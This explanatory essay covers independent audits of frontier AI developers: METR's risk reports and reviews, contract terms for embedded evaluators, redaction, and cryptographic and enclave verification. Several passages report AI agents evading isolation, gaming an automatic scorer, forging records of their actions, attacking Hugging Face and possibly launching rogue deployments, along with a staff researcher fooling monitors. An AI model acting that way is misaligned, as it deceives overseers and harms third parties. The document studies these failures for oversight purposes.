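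AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and assess the whole organisation. An auditor at this level could notice, for example, that a released model has good safeguards while staff use a more capable one without them. A company determined to deceive the auditor might still succeed. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

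An AAL-3 audit accepts fewer of the company's statements without checking them, but it still can't rule out serious deception. Only an AAL-4 audit could do that. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered both levels technically and organisationally infeasible.

Another proposal is for audit conclusions to expire. An auditor would state the conditions under which a finding holds, such as a particular model and set of safeguards, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. Because models change every few months, an assurance without such conditions would soon be unreliable.

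### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest example of this work so far. It covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

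METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report, published on 19 May. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made the deployment very hard to find and shut down.

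According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the capability tests included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR also examined reports, some shared privately by the companies, of agents that had exceeded their instructions or deceived users.

A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI agent to test the company's safeguards. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, a real agent would have had to plan in its written reasoning, and METR found that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. This exercise is much better evidence than a description of a monitoring system, but it covers only one company. METR said it would be excited to do similar work with other companies.

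The report assesses companies rather than individual models, and METR designed the process to run regularly without waiting for a launch. This suits models that companies use internally for months or never release. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

METR openly acknowledges that any company could silently leave the pilot, for any reason, before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR marked these changes only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The report omits some interesting supporting details without noting their removal.

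METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It left out some unflattering claims because it couldn't solidly defend them and didn't consider them particularly relevant. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships with developers influenced these choices, but stands by its conclusions.

None of these limits gives a strong reason to doubt the overall conclusion, which is unflattering to all four companies. They matter more for measuring progress, because readers can't tell from a finding about the group which company has improved. If a company left without announcement before the second round, the group's result could also change simply because its membership had. METR could alert readers to this by reporting how many companies started and finished each round.

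### A review of Anthropic's own argument

METR's earlier work on sabotage shows in more detail how a reviewer tests a single company's reasoning. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It considered nine routes to such an outcome, including a model that poisons its successors' training data and one that quietly does bad work on safety research.

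METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded each claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. METR saw an unredacted version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and samples of data from earlier tests.

METR also used an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that its conclusions depended on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one. The assumptions included the following:

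- Nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.
- The model had no special tools or features that METR didn't know about.
- Training had not punished the model for writing down thoughts about deception, which could teach it to hide them.
- Earlier versions of the model had not deliberately done badly on tests.

Written answers can be false or mistaken, so METR asked Anthropic to make them visible to its own staff, who might notice errors. METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By publication, it had managed to interview only one employee and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

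The most valuable result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had initially answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This mattered because Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and such pressure could make a model's reasoning look more innocent than it was. There is no sign that Anthropic had tried to mislead anyone, but a reviewer who filed the checklist without asking for details would have accepted its first answer.

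Other answers remained unverified. Anthropic supplied estimates of "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, to support its view that Claude Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap from an earlier model. METR could not directly check these estimates. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy concerning sabotage risks. This is reassuring only if staff knew what to report and felt safe reporting it.

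METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Anthropic was overconfident about how much its tests could reveal. A model might learn to recognise a test, or to pursue a bad goal, without writing about it. METR recorded six significant issues and seventeen minor ones in an earlier draft, and three significant and nine minor ones in the final version. The review improved the report, but some of the final issues were new. METR has acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

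METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 used the same method (METR, 2026). METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

In November, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had read both the public and private versions and had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Testing Anthropic's released models would not have uncovered this discrepancy.

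Outsiders can check METR's finding only to a limited extent. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, though METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to accelerate.

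### The Hugging Face investigation

An evaluator can also check a developer's account after something has gone wrong. After the July attack on Hugging Face, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they cooperated or tried to conceal their actions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach were out of scope.

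METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes behaviour that testing one agent at a time couldn't have revealed. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, and had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

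The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents coordinated the others and assigned them work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. They also developed ways to fake records of their actions. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain such forgeries, although all the ones it noticed were small experiments.

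Earlier assessments had not prepared outsiders for this. In the spring, METR had found that agents were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering. In June, it had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The forged records are a particular problem for verification because a checker who regrades transcripts normally assumes they show what the agent did.

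The investigation also shows one way to check whether evidence is complete. The researchers initially worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out what was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for their authors' transcripts in the set. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers found the authors' transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

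OpenAI then supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the researchers traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set, though six of these matches were less exact. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. This slightly overstates the result, because the 95% interval for 99 out of 100 starts at 94.6%, but the improvement was still very large. The researchers learned only from the larger set that agents had successfully forged parts of their records. They would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the two days that OpenAI originally planned.

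Its weakest point was the analysis that the researchers had to give to AI agents because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and produced over a thousand pages. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

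GPT-5.6 Sol had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, though the researchers noticed no specific lie. Another developer's model would have been a more independent assistant, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read its transcripts.

The outside researchers could not run the main model, an internal research model that made up about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of such incidents needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The outside researchers had nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff members. They could describe what the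 agents did, but not how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

### Capacity, funding and immature science

In October 2026, after Anthropic agreed to let METR's researchers work inside the company, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expects a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents, and thinks whatever the team doesn't get to will go unmentioned. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects his comments and those of other security vendors.

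The Hugging Face investigation supports him. The researchers had AI agents search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, but didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis from three of the searches. A small team can check a narrow claim well, since a random sample of 59 transcripts is enough to detect a 5% error rate in an archive of any size. But random sampling is a poor way to find one agent in a million that does something terrible. Small teams should therefore choose a few important claims and check them thoroughly, and nobody should treat their silence on other matters as approval.

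Critics also worry about who pays. METR doesn't accept compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. In the Hugging Face investigation alone, it used about $400,000 in OpenAI computing credits. Those credits were useful only for the work, so they are less worrying than a fee, but METR would have struggled to do the investigation without them.

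An evaluator's dependence on developers' goodwill is a bigger problem than any fee they pay it. METR worried during the Hugging Face investigation that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in next time, and it acknowledges that this influenced its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. An unpaid evaluator would have the same worry. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms of engagement and observe a cooling-off period before moving to or from a developer. Those are good rules, but a legal duty to admit auditors, such as the one Illinois plans from 2028, would do more to reduce evaluators' worry about being invited back.

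The objection that the science is too immature is partly right, because better access doesn't settle disagreements about what the evidence means. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities they study are also getting harder to measure. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant.

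But this uncertainty affects some claims much more than others. An evaluator doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to establish that a developer ran a test ten times, misgraded some of the answers or tested a different version from the one it sold. It is much harder to establish whether a model that passes the test is safe, and for now an evaluator's answer is an expert opinion. Evaluators should report the two kinds of finding separately, so that readers don't put too much trust in a judgement about risk because the records were checked well.

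## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish

Outside evaluators can report either kind of finding only as far as their contract with the developer allows. Nearly everything they learn inside the company is confidential, and Reuters saw one contract that can stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Companies often impose such terms on suppliers, but here the company that can refuse consent is also the subject of the report.

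These contracts mattered less when outsiders mainly tested models shortly before launch, because other people could run similar tests once a model was public. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes this testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to assess a particular ability. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that it reported such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". In an embedded assessment, evaluators work for a period on the developer's premises and in its systems, so they also see training records, monitoring and staff habits. Outsiders cannot reconstruct that information if the developer removes it from the report.

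### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said that month that they should have "editorial independence". According to Reuters's summary of principles OpenAI set out, developers and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Evaluators should also control their findings, while developers should be able to protect sensitive information. These principles are sensible, but they don't settle who decides when a finding is sensitive.

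Two people familiar with OpenAI's and Anthropic's negotiations with evaluators told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. OpenAI replied that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open whether the account was accurate for some of them.

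Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. Anthropic had named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, in September, while the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic could block its report by withholding approval.

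Even under the more generous terms, an evaluator that controls its conclusions may be unable to show readers why they are right. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion but not most of the evidence it found most informative.

In a public letter in September, evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation as their minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

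### OpenAI's four agreements

The most detailed public example of such contracts comes from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an announcement on 16 November 2026 of agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord. The terms differ a good deal between the four:

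| Evaluator | Task | Extent | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
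| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a second assessment, of monitoring, still under negotiation | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and transcripts | A report with redactions and no results on internal-only models; the full version goes to a board committee |

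None of this amounts to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised, as Transluce explicitly says of its own agreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The access is still much better than most evaluators have had before, and no law required OpenAI to give it. But OpenAI has so far kept only part of its promise and should not get credit for keeping all of it.

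### Scope

When a developer and an evaluator agree on a scope, the developer avoids an open-ended search through its secrets and the evaluator gets a job it can finish. But the developer could also use the scope to exclude a problem it already knows about. METR will set its own priorities within a single run of reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. If METR becomes suspicious about another run, it will need a new agreement to investigate it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that this scope is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and, according to thezvi, had also asked to analyse internal incidents.

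thezvi also points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although the public would easily understand a failure to do so.

Apollo will assess four specific, falsifiable claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The third is the hardest to confirm, because supporting it would take a nearly complete record of internal use, while one transcript of an attempt would refute it. If OpenAI supplies only transcripts that its monitors have flagged, Apollo cannot find attempts that the monitors missed.

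Transluce negotiated a good protection against too narrow a scope. It can ask for more access during the project. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused to share the results of a particular test, readers would at least know which test to ask about.

### Staff approval, payment and conflicts of interest

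OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models. However, a developer could use its veto to exclude the researcher most likely to find a problem, and the remaining team might never know what it had missed. The evaluator could reduce this risk by publishing how many people the developer rejected and on which permitted grounds, without naming them.

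Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Like METR's computing credits, this support is less worrying than a fee, but it gives the developer another way to limit an investigation. An evaluator that runs out of computing power halfway through a search for rare failures will find fewer of them, and may report that it found none. The evaluator should therefore report how much computing power it requested and received.

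Conflicts of interest can also arise without payment. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but readers of its findings should know that OpenAI was a potential buyer. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI also resembles a consulting job more than an audit, since it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Such work may well make models safer, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as independent verification. Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, so any business Accenture does with Anthropic is relevant too.

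OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which limit how soon people can move between evaluators and developers. These rules protect readers from biased evaluations and help keep developers' trade secrets from rivals. Reuters reports that negotiators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also make it harder for one team to run the same test at two companies. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, it would be better to apply the ban to individuals than to whole organisations.

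### What employees can tell an evaluator

Employees can save an evaluator weeks of work by explaining which records matter. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

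This protects the company from accidental leaks and saves staff from constant interruptions. It also makes it hard for an employee to report a failure in confidence. California's whistleblower protections may not cover a conversation with a private evaluator.

A second rule limits what Apollo can publish from the conversations it does have. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or if OpenAI provides a formal attestation (a signed statement that it is true). If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the finding itself.

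The rule is useful because employees can be wrong, and a published rumour could harm the company and the evaluator. An attestation also puts OpenAI on record, and a false one about a catastrophic risk might expose it to penalties in California. But some problems leave few records. If a manager pressed a safety team to approve a launch early, the only evidence might be several people's memories. Even if five employees independently gave Apollo the same account, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by refusing to attest to it. A better rule would let evaluators publish an account that several employees had confirmed separately, alongside the company's denial.

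OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October, which may make employees less willing to talk. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside researchers.

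The two sides give very different accounts of the dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that the dismissals would teach remaining staff not to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

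OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October, its research leaders said an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They did not describe the breach, which they called an individual employment matter. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that they remain committed to embedding outside evaluators.

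Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI may have had a good reason that it can't discuss, and the three researchers may sincerely believe that it didn't. The effect on other employees is the same either way. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute over sensitive information and contact with outsiders, but they don't know exactly what was allowed. OpenAI could reduce the damage by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

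All three have criticised the November agreements, arguing that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Balesni recalls asking colleagues, in the week he left, why outside evaluators had to negotiate for small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more. He says nobody had a good answer.

### Advance review and redaction

Apollo and Transluce write their own reports. OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Seeing a report early lets a developer correct factual errors and catch details that would help an attacker, but the evaluator may soften the report to stay on good terms with the developer. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI, though they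 say that, apart from the redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions was lost. An evaluator could guard against this risk by giving its draft conclusions to a third party before the developer sees them, so that someone could later compare them with the published ones.

Transluce's redaction clause is too broad. It covers non-public information, and almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI has grounds to request the removal of practically any evidence. Apollo's agreement is better because OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But many unfavourable findings, such as a working attack on a safeguard, are also confidential for another reason, and the clause lets OpenAI remove those. OpenAI can even ask to remove evidence that supports Apollo's conclusions.

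Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive behaviour in its released models but only 40% in an internal one. Transluce could publish only the first figure, so its report would be accurate but make OpenAI's tests look much better than they are. The rule protects unreleased products, since a competitor could learn something from detailed results. But a rule that withheld only the model's name, abilities and design would be enough, and would let Transluce publish how well OpenAI's tests worked on the model. Transluce does not say whether it could publish these results if OpenAI later released the model.

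The full version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is valuable because executives can't keep a bad result from the people who oversee them. The committee can also compare the full version with the public one and ask why they differ. However, the committee is part of the organisation under review, and the public can't see what it does with the full version.

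### Time to fix problems, and disputes

An evaluator that finds a weakness normally gives the developer time to fix it before publishing, a practice known in computer security as responsible disclosure. OpenAI's protocols allow for this. METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August and announced the results about ten weeks later, on 22 October. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

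A delay like that is reasonable, but without a deadline a developer can put off publication until the model is obsolete. Google's security research team, Project Zero, usually gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. A similar limit would work for most weaknesses in AI safeguards, with extensions for those that are unusually dangerous. The evaluator should also test the fix before publishing, so that readers have evidence that it works.

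When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This process should settle most misunderstandings quickly and keep secrets inside the company. But every stage is within OpenAI or its foundation, and delay favours OpenAI, since a three-week dispute over access would use up half of Transluce's pilot. An outside arbitrator with clearance to read the disputed passage would be fairer. A simpler improvement would be to let the evaluator publish if the dispute is still unresolved after, say, two weeks.

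### What readers can infer from a redaction

Evaluators often defend these restrictions by pointing to their right to describe them. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and it will list the questions it could not answer. Transluce can also disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions significantly affected its conclusions.

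To see how much this helps, suppose an evaluator tests ten safeguards, of which eight work and two fail. The developer redacts both failures because publishing them would help attackers. What readers learn depends on what the evaluator can tell them:

| What the evaluator can disclose | What readers can infer |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the redactions | Eight safeguards passed, with no sign that there were others |
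| That the developer redacted some results | The published results are incomplete, by an unknown amount |
| That it redacted two results out of ten | Between none and two failed, so the failure rate is at most 20% |
| The evaluator's overall conclusion as well | Whether the hidden results should worry them, if they trust the evaluator |

Readers can infer a little more if they know roughly how developers use redactions. Suppose that 20% of results are bad, and that a developer redacts 60% of its bad results and 20% of its good ones. Of 100 results, it would redact 12 bad ones and 16 good ones. For a reader who learns that a result was redacted, the chance that it is bad therefore roughly doubles, from 20% to 12/28, or about 43%.

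Readers can't infer the developer's motives from the same calculation. Even an honest developer might redact bad results three times as often as good ones, since a successful attack is more dangerous to publish than a failed one. Readers also can't tell how serious a hidden failure is. One of the two safeguards might have failed in a rare case that hardly matters, or it might have let through working instructions for a weapon.

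Redactions make claims of progress especially hard to verify. If the evaluator repeats the exercise a year later and the developer again redacts two of the ten results, the number of failures could have risen from none to two, fallen from two to none or stayed the same. The evaluator could solve this without revealing any secret by publishing the total number of failures in each year. If the developer redacts the totals too, readers can't tell whether the number of failures changed, even if the evaluator is allowed to disclose the redaction.

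The right is therefore most useful when the evaluator also controls its conclusions, as METR did in its November assessment. Readers could tell in which direction Anthropic's public report was misleading and roughly what kinds of evidence were missing, but they had to trust METR on how strong that evidence was.

### Common rules for evaluators

METR has worked under very different confidentiality rules, even within one year. In its four-company pilot, METR let each company approve which of its non-public facts could appear in the report. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI accompanied them on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. METR and Redwood could not disclose those redactions on their own, though they expected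 more transparency in future. The November terms for Apollo and Transluce are clearly better on this point.

Rules about devices and escorts are usually better than rules about publication, because they make it harder for evaluators to carry away secrets but don't stop them from publishing a damaging conclusion. An escort might discourage employees from speaking freely, so evaluators should be able to hold some interviews in private.

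A common standard would also make it harder for a developer to offer each evaluator different terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for their work. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in its final report. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare assessments and notice when a developer gives a critical evaluator less access than a friendly one.

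However, documenting conditions under AEF-1 is different from meeting them, and a voluntary standard can't force a developer to accept either. Evaluators would have more influence if they agreed to refuse any contract that fell below the minimum. Refusing would be hard for a small organisation whose work depends on access, and the developer might choose a less demanding evaluator. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

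## Technical ways to prove a result without revealing it

Many of these contract terms exist because evaluators have to see a developer's secrets before they can check its claims. Several technical methods reduce how much they need to see. A developer could use them to prove, for example, that attacks succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts on a particular model, without revealing the attacks or the model. So far developers have used these methods mainly in trials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in place.

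### Commitments

The simplest method is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a test in advance while keeping it secret. It relies on a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Before testing, the developer publishes hashes of the questions, the scoring rule and the model's weights. Later, the developer shows the files to an evaluator, who recomputes the hashes. If the developer has replaced 50 difficult prompts in the meantime, the hash of the questions won't match the published one.

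The developer publishes c = H(m ‖ r), where H is the hash function, m is the material and r is a long random number appended to it. Without r, anyone could uncover a hashed result such as "4 of 200" by hashing all 201 possible results and seeing which one matched.

Hashing takes so little compute that the developer can also commit to every transcript. It hashes each one, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that final hash. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one transcript out of a million and prove it was in the original set by supplying just 20 other hashes. An evaluator can choose its random sample after the final hash is published, when it is too late for the developer to change the transcripts.

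Commitments could be especially useful for measuring progress. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a developer could publish the hash of a private benchmark and use the benchmark on successive models without releasing it. If Google had done this for its Gemini cards, readers would at least have known which comparisons used the same test.

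A developer can commit to an easy test as easily as a hard one, and South and colleagues concede that a score on a secret benchmark carries no information by itself. The developer also knows the questions, so it can train its next model on them. It can also commit to ten tests and open only the one with the best result. A public log with numbered entries would make this harder if the developer eventually had to open every entry to an evaluator, but the developer could still hide tests by leaving them out of the log.

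### Protected hardware that signs its work

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not that anyone ran the test in it. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can supply that evidence. It is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. A confidential test in an enclave works roughly like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it.
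2. The enclave starts up and encrypts everything in its memory.
3. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation against the software they agreed on. Only then do they send in the model and the test, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

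The evaluator can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. The published attestation shows which software ran the test, the hashes of the test and the model, and the score.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version on Amazon's enclaves, using ordinary processors and no graphics chip (GPU). They tested Llama-3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. To fit the model into the enclave, they compressed it to 4 bits per parameter.

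| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model, inside the enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

At the prices in the paper's table, the enclave is about 48 times as expensive as a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is the ratio for the processor without an enclave, so the lack of a GPU is the larger factor, and the enclave itself only about doubles the cost. Two hundred answers of 500 tokens each would cost only $5.80, though they would take 15 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

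The accuracy column is more worrying because the compressed and original models differed by 7.5 points. The enclave can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. If a developer sells the uncompressed model, a proof about the compressed one would cover a slightly different product.

Enclaves on GPUs make compression less necessary, and in 2026 Google tried them on its own model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, on prompts from AILuminate, a partly secret safety benchmark. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had ever processed and graded the answers itself. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts. These tests went well beyond the first trial in 2024, in which OpenMined, the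 UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, and five questions from a public biology dataset. That trial took under two hours to run, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

The Gemini test also involved secret code. A developer may not want to show how its model runs, but an evaluator can't be sure that hidden code won't copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose restricting the hidden code to a list of basic mathematical operations that cannot send data. The enclave checks that the code follows this restriction and reports the result to the evaluator.

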